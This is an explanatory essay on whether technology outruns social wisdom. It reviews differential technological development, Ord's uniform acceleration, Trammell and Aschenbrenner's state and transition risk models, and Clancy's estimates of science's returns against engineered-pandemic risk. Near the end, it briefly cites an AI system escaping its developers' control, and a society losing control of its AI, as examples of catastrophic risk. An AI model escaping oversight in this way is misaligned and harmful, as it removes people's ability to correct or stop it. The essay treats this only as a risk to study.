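# Technology and social wisdom: does AI risk depend on which technologies are speeded up?

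## What does it mean to say that technology is outrunning wisdom?

People who worry that technology is outrunning wisdom think that societies often acquire new technical powers before they are ready for them. Readiness depends on what a society knows about the consequences, whether its institutions can act on that knowledge, and whether its members care about all those the power will affect. On this view, the same invention would do less harm if it came later or if people had prepared sooner. Writers on the subject focus most on advanced artificial intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives as one reason that AI that could stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technical development into years or months.

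The atomic bomb is an older and better documented case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), begins the story in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States used the resulting weapon on two Japanese cities. Szilard had argued unsuccessfully for a demonstration over an unpopulated area. After the war many of the scientists favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then the government had taken control of nuclear policy away from them. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and at the peak of the Cold War there were about 70,000 warheads.

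Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have any. Bostrom partly credits treaties for the small number of nuclear states. He also considers it lucky that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, he thinks the secret would eventually have leaked and many cities would have been destroyed.

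### The parts of social wisdom

Social wisdom is a society's ability to use its powers well. It consists of knowledge of consequences, institutions that can act on that knowledge, and the moral concern that guides them. Any of these can lag behind a new power while the others keep up.

Rutherford was mistaken because he lacked knowledge, but that kind of ignorance ends as soon as the device works. Ignorance about how a technology will change other people's behaviour lasts longer. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Although the shield looks purely defensive, many analysts claimed that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash in response. An engineer could know everything about the interceptors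 without knowing whether those analysts were right.

People can understand a danger perfectly well and still lack institutions that can deal with it. In Bostrom's imagined history of the easy bomb, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the discovery. In the real history, he and Einstein did reach a government with the power to act, and it built the bomb as quickly as possible. Bostrom calls the general problem the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. And although many people have ordinary selfish motives, a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

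A society can also lack moral concern, even when its knowledge and institutions are in good order. Brian Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013, last updated 2015), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of companies marketing violent video games by advertising that the enemies are conscious and lifelike. Everyone involved could have the facts right, and a regulator might be able to ban the games, but whether it would do so depends on whether enough people care about such beings. Tomasik would rather wait for conscious software until society is wiser and more humane.

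A society can be very strong in one respect and weak in another. The Manhattan Project produced the bomb so soon partly because it was an extremely capable institution with excellent physics. It is also hard to take "outrunning" literally, as a comparison of two speeds, because wisdom has no unit and may not be a single quantity. The claim is easier to examine if we ask whether a society would handle a particular technology better if it arrived later. Tomasik puts the question this way when he imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so rapidly that they reach the verge of general AI. He grants that their beliefs and institutions would have improved along the way, but says they would still have made decisions with less understanding, less philosophical sophistication, worse political structures and worse social norms than people who had had centuries more. How far waiting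 by itself brings such improvements is a disputed empirical question.

### From a complaint to a strategy

Tomasik opens his essay with two famous remarks. Isaac Asimov lamented that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom", and Einstein said that the power of the atom had changed "everything save our modes of thinking". Asimov compares rates, so on his account the gap grows every year, whereas Einstein describes a jump, after which thinking might in principle catch up. Neither remark includes advice about what to do.

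Bostrom supplied some in 2002. He doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, since no ban could be fully enforced with many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he thought people could affect how fast various technologies develop, and possibly the order in which they appear. He proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. According to *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, since technology both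 raises and lowers risk.

The definition does not settle which technologies are dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom himself listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies worth having early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it would help with other threats, especially nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree, and wonders how much such lists reflect whichever danger people are discussing at the time.

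By 2019 Bostrom had changed the wording slightly. He wrote of slowing the *development* of dangerous technologies instead of their implementation, and he included technologies that reduce existential risks from nature as well as from other technologies among those to hasten. In *Existential Risk*, he defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

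Bostrom also explained how the order of inventions relates to wisdom. Even if humanity will eventually develop every technology it can, the date of an invention matters because it determines whether a protective technology exists yet and what sort of society receives the invention. *Differential technological development*, a 2020 summary of the idea, quotes a similar passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he adds that it also matters who develops the technology. Bostrom concludes that people may want to delay the riskiest inventions, or at least avoid speeding them up, but his argument depends heavily on the condition that civilisation is gradually becoming better at handling dangerous inventions.

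For AI, technology turned out to be too narrow a category. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that a good outcome also seems to depend on solving certain problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone builds a superhuman AI. A solution to a problem in value theory is not a technology in the usual sense, so Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this means that work on safety should outpace work on capability.

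Tomasik borrowed their phrase and applied it to society at large. He suggests advancing such things as social science, philosophical reflection, liberal-arts education, a cosmopolitan outlook and political institutions for cooperation. He expects AI to control the long-run future unless a catastrophe comes first, so he thinks everything else, including these, ultimately matters through its influence on AI.

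By this point several terms were in use for overlapping ideas. Michael Aird sorted them out in a 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk. He noticed that Bostrom's original concept could not have expressed Tomasik's main thought, because it compares technologies with one another and Tomasik compares technology as a whole with other things. Nor is everything on Tomasik's list intellectual. A country that adopts democracy may need no new idea to do so. Aird proposed *differential progress* as the widest term: giving priority to risk-reducing developments of any kind over risk-increasing ones. Differential intellectual progress is then one part of it, and differential technological development a part of that part. (When Bostrom counts institutional designs and ideologies as "technology", as he does in 2019, his principle and differential progress come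 to roughly the same thing.)

In Aird's definition, "progress" is a neutral word, so the spread of nationalism could count as risk-increasing progress. The definition also concerns only risk. Mosquito nets that save infants may therefore be an excellent use of money without advancing differential progress. Slowing a very slightly risky technology might count as differential progress and still be a mistake, if the technology would have made many people's lives much better.

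The wider idea also avoids one of Nielsen's objections to the narrower one. He observes that differential technological development assumes the cure for technology is more technology, and so shifts power towards the people who understand technology. Much of what Tomasik recommends is not technological.

### Tomasik's ranking, and why he prefers a slower world

Tomasik tentatively ranks broad categories of work. He writes that, as a general heuristic, advancing technology "may be net negative", though there are plenty of exceptions depending on the technology. He thinks advancing social science is probably net positive in general. The humanities and pure natural sciences can also be positive, but probably less so per unit of effort than the social sciences.

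He does not measure any of this. He gives little reason for ranking social science first beyond the remark that it comes "logically prior to everything else", by which he presumably means that people need to know how to live and decide together before they can put other knowledge to good use. The ranking is "per unit of effort", so it concerns what one more year of work would add, and he could hold it while thinking the humanities enormously valuable in total. Within the natural sciences, he guesses that popularising mathematics, physics, ecology or palaeontology does more good than harm, but he finds the question "murkier" for computer science, neuroscience and AI, which are closer to application. He calls the ranking an extremely broad generalisation and draws only modest advice from it. If a cousin is choosing between physics with philosophy and electrical engineering, he thinks these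 considerations should push one's advice slightly towards the former. He guesses that direct work on the philosophy and strategy of AI is worth more per dollar than general encouragement to reflect.

Tomasik's case for a slower and more reflective world starts from what happens in an arms race. Each team is under pressure to build something that can win, even if it is much worse than what the team ideally wants and ignores what the other teams want. With more time, the teams can bargain over what to build. In an invented example, two teams are equally likely to win a race. The winner, having rushed, gets 40 per cent of what it wants and the loser gets nothing, so each team can expect 20 per cent on average. If they slow down and build a system that gives each side 50 per cent of what it wants, both more than double their expected gain, and neither has to adopt the other's values. This is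 what Tomasik means when he calls the project positive-sum.

The argument holds only if the slowdown is general. If the people chasing fast breakthroughs keep their pace while everyone else stops to think, careful people are less likely to win, and the world may be worse off than before. Tomasik calls this "selective reflectiveness" and warns against it. However, he does not think the danger is decisive between countries. If the United States slowed down and China did not, he guesses that any harm from a shift in control would be very small compared with the effect of faster technology on the whole planet, especially since most non-military technology spreads across borders anyway.

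Tomasik's first concern is to reduce suffering, and he says he would replace "risk" with "suffering" in the definition of differential intellectual progress. He argues that an AI built in a hurry is less likely to include safeguards against suffering inside its own computations, for example in simulations detailed enough to contain sentient beings. Bostrom's concern is existential risk, and his rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Building AI in a hurry threatens both aims, so both men have a reason to want more time before it arrives.

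That agreement about speed does not extend to goals. Tomasik expects space colonisation to increase suffering massively, whereas many of those who want humanity to fulfil its potential would count colonisation as a success. They can still cooperate to avoid a race, since a rushed outcome is likely to be bad by either standard.

### Three claims under one slogan

Talk of technology outrunning wisdom tends to mix three claims:

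- All technology is moving too fast.
- Some technologies should come later than others.
- People should advance wisdom, whatever technology does.

The history of the bomb shows how much these views differ in practice. Someone who thought all technology was moving too fast would have wanted to slow physics as a whole, including the work that would benefit medicine and industry. Someone who cared about the order in which technologies arrive would have left most of physics alone and held back work on ways to produce fissile material. Bostrom gives a present-day example in laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. He would discourage research on it because any technique that makes weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant removes a barrier to proliferation, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for that. Someone who cared mainly about wisdom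 would have started work on international control well before 1945, without needing a view on when the bomb ought to arrive.

One can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. Bostrom proposed the claim about order instead of the claim about all technology, and in 2002 he also named peace and international cooperation as worthy goals in almost any scenario. Tomasik leans towards all three claims, with varying confidence. He says only that technology in general "may" be net negative, but he thinks it is probably bad to speed up computer hardware and artificial consciousness, and probably good to advance social science.

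The claims are also open to different objections. Slowing everything could leave the world less safe if it faces other dangers while it waits. The claim about order depends on someone being able to tell in advance which technologies are dangerous, and Nielsen reports that even well-informed people disagree about this. Some tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, others that they are obviously offensive. Hardly anyone opposes advancing wisdom, but Tomasik points out that forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and similar aids to public judgement would indirectly speed up technology too, and he asks whether they might accelerate arms races if militaries adopted them.

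## Does speeding up all progress at once raise or lower the risk?

Over the past few centuries, people have become healthier, richer and freer as their tools and institutions improved, and better at coping with famines and epidemics. This record counts against the claim that all technology is moving too fast. A natural inference is that further progress will be good too, and that it would be better to have it sooner.

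Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, rejected this inference in 2014. He accepts the historical record and thinks society greatly underrates what growth has done for human welfare. He also thinks the ordinary argument is right for anyone who cares only about the next hundred years, or perhaps the next five hundred, but he disagrees about the very long run. He argues that better tools improve life at the time and make it easier to build still better ones. That explains the historical correlation, so the correlation is weak evidence about anything the explanation does not cover. Material progress must also level off at some point. Christiano cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that if growth continued at 1 per cent of its present rate for 1 per cent of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as modern society. People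 born long after progress levels off will live equally well whether that happened in one year or the next.

It still matters to those people whether civilisation got that far, and in what condition. Christiano observes that we create almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs. Faster progress improves our ability to cope with them, but also brings them forward at almost the same rate. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been a lot more pleasant, and then the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. So Christiano cares much less about the overall speed of progress than about how fast people create problems relative to how fast they learn to solve them. For example, he thinks faster AI progress would be a huge boon to the present generation, but that understanding where AI is going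 is probably more important.

A critic objected that some dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile aliens, do not depend on technological progress, and that a more advanced civilisation would have a better chance of surviving them. Even a risk of 0.01 per cent a year comes to about 10 per cent over a thousand years. Christiano accepted the logic but thought the effect was small. If all progress comes a year earlier, people can defend themselves against natural disasters a year sooner, so the gain is one year's worth of natural risk, however many centuries progress lasts. He put that risk below 0.01 per cent. He added that cutting natural risk by 1 per cent for a year would do about as much good as speeding up the whole world's progress by 1 per cent for a year, and should be far cheaper given how little anyone spends on it. The critic also doubted that people know how to steer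 progress, whereas they have often managed to speed it up. Christiano's figures do not address this doubt, which does not depend on the size of the natural risk.

### Does the end come forward too?

*On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, isolates the central point in this exchange. Ord imagines a burst of progress that leaves everything a year ahead of where it would have been, including science, the economy, culture and moral norms. In this *uniform acceleration*, every kind of progress comes forward by the same amount and the order of events stays the same. If life generally gets better over time, each calendar year after the burst is better than it would have been. But humanity will not last forever, and Ord asks whether its end would also come a year earlier.

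Suppose humanity has five years left, and that the quality of life in those years would be 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 70 |
| A year ahead, with an end date set by outside causes | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 80 |
| A year ahead, with an end that progress itself brings | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | – | 60 |

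If the end date is fixed, people skip a year worth 10 and gain one worth 20, but if progress causes the end, they skip the same year and gain nothing. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best music sooner but hears one song fewer. The remaining years are better on average (15 rather than 14), but the average over the original five years falls from 14 to 12.

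The Sun burning out or an asteroid impact would be an end of the fixed kind. Nuclear war, using up resources too early, or a slow accumulation of bureaucracy and decadence would be an end that progress brings. Ord does not try to say which kind is more likely, and he says explicitly that he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad. He complains that people who argue for progress rarely mention the issue, although it determines whether advancing progress is good or bad. He suspects that economists missed it because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always another good year to bring forward. Discounting also hides the problem, because a society that cared little enough about later years would prefer the bottom row of the table to the top one. Ord finds it troubling to justify progress by neglecting the people at the end.

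He also allows that progress may still be better than stasis, and worth protecting if it is fragile, even if humanity eventually brings about its own end.

Both of Ord's simple cases have a definite last year, but for many real dangers the date of the end is a matter of chance. A nuclear war, for example, could happen in any year in which the weapons exist, or not at all.

### Risk from the years spent

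The economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner model that chance directly in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They use the *hazard rate*, the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over all future years gives the *cumulative risk*, X. The probability that the catastrophe never happens is e^(−X), so an X of 0.05 means a 95 per cent chance of survival and an X of 1 means about 37 per cent.

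At first they assume that the hazard rate depends only on A, the world's level of technology. At one level it may be easy to engineer a pathogen and hard to make a vaccine in time, and at a later level the reverse. Technology passes through every level once, so they can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ hazard(A) ÷ speed(A) dA

Here speed(A) is how fast technology is advancing when it reaches level A. The faster it advances, the less time the world spends at that level. Suppose the world must cross a range of technology levels where the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year. Crossing it in fifty years adds 0.05 to X, and crossing it in twenty-five adds 0.025. This is *state risk*, which accrues for every year spent at a given level of technology.

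The result holds even if faster progress makes the next few years more dangerous. In this model, the hazard rate climbs sooner, but the same dangerous levels would otherwise have come later and lasted longer. People living through the acceleration might well see the rising hazard rate and wrongly conclude that growth was reducing their chances of survival. The one exception is a world in which the hazard rate never falls quickly enough for X to be finite. Catastrophe is then certain, so a temporary acceleration cannot make it more probable, although it may well bring it forward, as in the bottom row of the table.

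Stopping technological progress is much worse than slowing it. If technology stood still forever at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than one chance in twenty thousand of lasting ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

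The lead has to last, though. If a boost puts technology ahead for a few years before it falls back to its old path, the world has only swapped some years at one hazard rate for the same number at another, which raises X whenever the hazard rate is climbing.

All this concerns dangers that people create. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural dangers, citing an estimate that the natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. If that is right, Christiano conceded more to his critic than he needed to, because his ceiling of 0.01 per cent is more than eighty times the natural risk.

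### Why a richer world might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose an economic reason why the hazard rate might eventually fall. In the second version of their model, technology determines how much people could consume, and a planner decides how much of that to give up for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. Better technology raises the hazard rate, and giving up consumption lowers it. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, so the planner accepts the risk. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner starts to give up consumption for safety.

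The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution gets worse as a country industrialises and then improves once the country is rich enough to control it. Accelerating progress now also helps by bringing forward the period when society is rich and careful, and the prospect of a better future gives the planner more reason to be careful today. Matt Clancy, whose *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the dangers of faster science, summarises the result of Aschenbrenner's earlier model as fewer years of risk overall under acceleration.

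The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first concerns how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ. The hazard rate falls fast enough for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence for values above 1 and use 1.5. The second assumption is that people can always lower the hazard rate by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If they cannot, catastrophe is unavoidable in this model unless consumption falls to zero.

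Trammell and Aschenbrenner run one simulation, starting in 1949, with the present hazard rate set at 0.1 per cent a year to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. In it, humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. They then give the world a ten-year leap forward, which lowers X by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

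They chose some of the parameters to make the illustration clear, so the results aren't a forecast. Still, 0.7 points is a small gain from ten years of progress in everything. With the same parameters, halving the hazard rate for the next twenty years would do slightly more good without speeding anything up. In the simulation, nobody gives up any consumption for safety until about 2049, when the hazard rate peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this is unappealing, and show that a small change to the hazard function would allow some earlier spending on safety.

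Critics doubt that growing richer would reduce the risk. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model, consumption was the source of the risk. According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, David Thorstad objected that the growth of technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers, and that without the link to consumption the model gives no strong reason to expect those dangers to shrink. The 2024 model makes the hazard rate rise with technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the criticism.

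It does not answer an objection that Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, made to the 2019 draft. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of that draft, records his view that the level of consumption is not what matters most. A state may build dangerous weapons because it fears conquest, and a rich state can be as afraid as a poor one. If Shulman is right, growth could make everyone willing to pay for safety but still unable to agree to do so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede much of this. They assume that policy is optimal by the standards of a planner who may care little about the distant future, but they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that finds actual policy far from optimal even by those standards.

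They also give an example in which their own result fails. Suppose technology's contribution to the hazard rate grows over time, while separate safeguards multiply the hazard rate by 1/(1 + t)². The safeguards depend only on time, so faster technological progress doesn't make them improve sooner. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If technology speeds up to grow like (1 + t) to the power 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero.

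This example is the closest in the paper to the complaint that technology is outrunning wisdom. Speeding up technology makes things worse if treaties, norms and moral concern take a fixed number of years to mature, but it may make things better if they mature as people get richer. The mathematics cannot determine which is true.

### Risk from the steps taken

Some dangers, called *transition risk*, come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". Transition risk does not depend on how long the world then stays at the new level of technology.

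The simplest model of speeding up all progress is the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of 2016, in which each step forward carries a fixed chance of disaster. Doing a series of risky experiments sooner does not change the chance that one of them ends in catastrophe, just as someone who pulls the trigger six times in an hour is no more likely to die than someone who does so over a day. Skipping some of the experiments would lower that chance. So if all the risk comes from the steps themselves, stopping is the safest course, though merely slowing down may not reduce the risk at all.

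Speeding up all progress can change the total risk if the danger of each step depends on how many others are under way. When technology moves twice as fast, the world takes twice as many steps a year for half as many years. If the yearly risk exactly doubles, the total stays the same. Going faster is safer if the yearly risk less than doubles, which could happen where one safeguard covers many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against every laboratory at once. If the yearly risk more than doubles, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, going faster is more dangerous.

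An invented formula shows how this combines with state risk. Let g be the speed of progress relative to today's, and suppose that

X(g) = 0.6/g + 0.15g

The first term is state risk, which falls as the world spends fewer years at each level. The second is transition risk in a case where doubling the speed quadruples the yearly danger. Doubling the speed also halves the number of years, so the total transition risk doubles.

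| Speed (g) | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.075 | 1.275 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 47% |

Risk is lowest at twice today's speed, and at four times today's speed it is no lower than it is now. Swapping the two coefficients gives X(g) = 0.15/g + 0.6g. The risk at today's speed is still 0.75 and the lowest risk is still 0.60, but that minimum now comes at half today's speed. Someone who knew only the total risk at present therefore could not tell whether the world should go faster or slower.

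Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that under good policy, acceleration can lower even transition risk, because a faster pace of dangerous experiments gives the planner more reason to spend on safety. With standard estimates of γ, it does so in their model once this spending has begun. Before then, acceleration helps only if doubling the speed less than doubles the yearly danger. They add that their formula overstates how far one safeguard can cover many experiments, and that they have not studied transition risk thoroughly. It would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on this part of the paper.

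### The 2025 version

In *Securing Posterity*, an early popular article for Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner wrote that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety. In their more guarded 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that uniform acceleration typically lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged, with exceptions for sufficiently extreme policy failures and for risks that acceleration itself creates. They add that they have given no argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since much of the benefit they find in growth comes from reaching strict regulation sooner.

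In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. They use this result to challenge a literature that weighs growth against risk on the assumption that standing still is perfectly safe. Standing still is safe only if existing technology poses no such risk, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

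According to another quoted passage, the exception is that faster growth adds to transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. There may then be a limit to how fast it is safe to go, but the safest speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The invented formula also has a safest speed above zero for any positive coefficients, because state risk grows without limit as g approaches zero. That is a good reason not to stop all progress forever, though hardly anyone proposes doing so. It doesn't show whether the safest speed is above or below the present one. With the swapped coefficients, it is below.

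### Why the verdicts differ

These writers disagree less about the logic than about where the danger lies. Christiano told his critic that a year's progress amounts to a one-year pause in natural dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same reasoning to man-made dangers that persist from year to year, such as nuclear arsenals. Christiano could set those aside because he thought people so far "barely even have the ability to really mess things up", with climate change and a particularly bad nuclear war as possible exceptions. He is roughly right that a general speed-up changes little if most of the danger comes from things nobody has built yet and from the act of building them. But if much of it comes from living year after year with things that already exist, a general speed-up lowers the risk.

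Many dangers involve both transition risk and state risk. Building the first atomic bomb carried a transition risk, and the decades of standoff since then have carried a state risk. With AI, a system escaping control soon after its developers switched it on would be a transition risk, whereas the yearly chance that somebody uses a widely available AI to design a pathogen would be a state risk. Someone who worries mainly about escape has little reason to hurry, but worrying mainly about pathogens gives some reason to hurry towards better defences.

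In the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one participant argues that speeding up progress may be a mistake if the world is still at the foot of a very high peak of risk from advanced AI. The objection fails if the risk is purely a state risk and the peak's height is fixed, because crossing a high peak faster avoids more risk than crossing a low one faster. But it succeeds if people can use the time before the climb to lower the peak, as the participant also suggests. The participant adds that most people worried about existential risk are trying to raise the share of resources that goes to safety rather than to slow growth.

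Economists who consider AI separately from other technologies tend to be more cautious. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask what a rational representative person would do about transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the economy and society. They find that she would spend heavily on reducing the risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer not to develop such AI. They judge present spending on AI safety vastly insufficient. This is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result, since giving up one technology is very different from halting growth. But it casts some doubt on their assumption that a richer society can always lower the hazard rate by spending more, because a society that had already lost control of its AI might be unable to spend anything on safety.

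Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the result in their 2024 paper applies only to a perfectly balanced acceleration of everything that affects the hazard rate, not to bringing some technologies forward without the rest. They add that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk from pandemics more than any change in the speed of research as a whole. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, presents the paper and concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all", but the result doesn't support that conclusion because it doesn't cover changing the speed of AI alone. The newsletter also reports a more cautious finding by Jones, that people who care a lot about risk should be very wary of pushing AI forward for economic gain unless it would also lengthen their lives.

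No actual policy speeds up everything equally. A tax credit for research makes companies invent things sooner, but it does not make governments ratify treaties sooner or children grow up faster. AI that did decades of scientific work in a few years would make progress even more uneven, unless it sped up diplomacy and moral reflection to the same degree. Ord infers that if advancing everything together would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts is probably even worse than advancing everything. He thinks the parts to advance might be moral and institutional progress, and that there might even be a case for delaying science, technology and economic growth.

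## Is faster science still worth it once its dangers are counted?

Suppose a philanthropist funds an organisation that replicates important research, and this makes science more productive. People become healthier and richer sooner, but a discovery that also comes sooner lets a small group engineer a deadly virus before anyone has a defence against it. Whether the grant did more good than harm depends on the size of each effect. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has made the fullest attempt to estimate these effects, in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024).

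The grant speeds up academic science, but Clancy thinks it mostly doesn't speed up AI, whose pace depends on companies outside academia. It is therefore not the balanced acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner studied. AI may eventually end the danger from engineered viruses. If that danger starts a year early and ends when it would have ended anyway, people live through an extra year of it. Clancy also leaves out the risks of AI itself because he thinks the grant has little effect on AI's pace, so his answer covers only academic science and the biological dangers it might bring.

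### What a year of science buys

Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year and then resumes. He assumes that at some point, perhaps around 2038, small groups or even individuals become able to make viruses far deadlier than natural ones. In the period that follows, which he calls the "time of perils", everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying each year. A one-year pause in science delays the start of this period by a year.

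He introduces the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. If the parent lets science go ahead, the child and the future grandchild each face one more year of danger. With *U* as the value of a whole life, that costs 2*dU*. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild gets them. Higher income makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 per cent better, and better health adds about 0.26 per cent. Science is worth having if

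2*dU* < (0.125% + 0.26%) × *U*

which means that *d* must be below about 0.19 per cent a year.

The full model replaces this family with the world's population. A discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person, so the benefits start after 74 years. A new virus could cross the world in weeks or months. Stopping science for a year leaves incomes permanently 0.25 per cent lower. Each person also loses about ten weeks of life, a little over half of the usual annual gain in life expectancy. Clancy follows Open Philanthropy in valuing health highly, treating one year of healthy life saved as equal to raising 200 people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year.

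Clancy also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, most probably because of AI, that past trends no longer help predict the effects of science. The chance of avoiding such a change for 74 years is only about 22 per cent, so the model discounts the benefits heavily even before counting any harm from viruses. Someone who expects transformative AI sooner than Clancy does should discount them even more.

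In the version he prefers, health gains shrink as lifespans approach a limit, and a pause in science doesn't change how many people are born. In a simpler version, a pause permanently slows population growth, which makes science look much more valuable. The table shows the value of an average dollar spent on science, as a multiple of the value of giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

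| Source of the risk figure | Added deaths per year, as a share of the population | Preferred version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 69 | 331 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 | 326 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 | 239 |
| Break-even, preferred version | 0.1315% | 0 | – |
| Break-even, simpler version | 0.1545% | – | 0 |

Clancy puts the return at roughly 70 times the cash transfer in his summary and around 60 in his conclusions. Faster science would only break even if engineered viruses killed somewhat more people every year than covid-19 did in 2021, when excess deaths were about 0.1 per cent of the world's population. This threshold hardly depends on the version, although the returns differ by a factor of about five. Even the experts' figure is less than a third of the threshold, so faster science comes out well ahead if no catastrophe ends civilisation.

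### Where the risk figures come from

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. Participants first made forecasts alone. They revised them after superforecasters had talked with other superforecasters and specialists with other specialists, and again after the two kinds of group had argued with each other. Finally, they saw the work of other groups and could revise their forecasts once more. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030. Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for a long time, they also rewarded people on some questions for predicting what the other participants would say.

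Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

Superforecasters and experts were fairly close on the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, with medians of 4 per cent and 10.25 per cent. The gap grows when Clancy turns such answers into yearly risks for his model, because the experts expected danger to rise more steeply around the middle of the century and thought a pandemic far more likely to kill everyone if one came. Clancy estimates that the experts' figure for added mortality is 18 times the superforecasters', and their figure for extinction 143 times.

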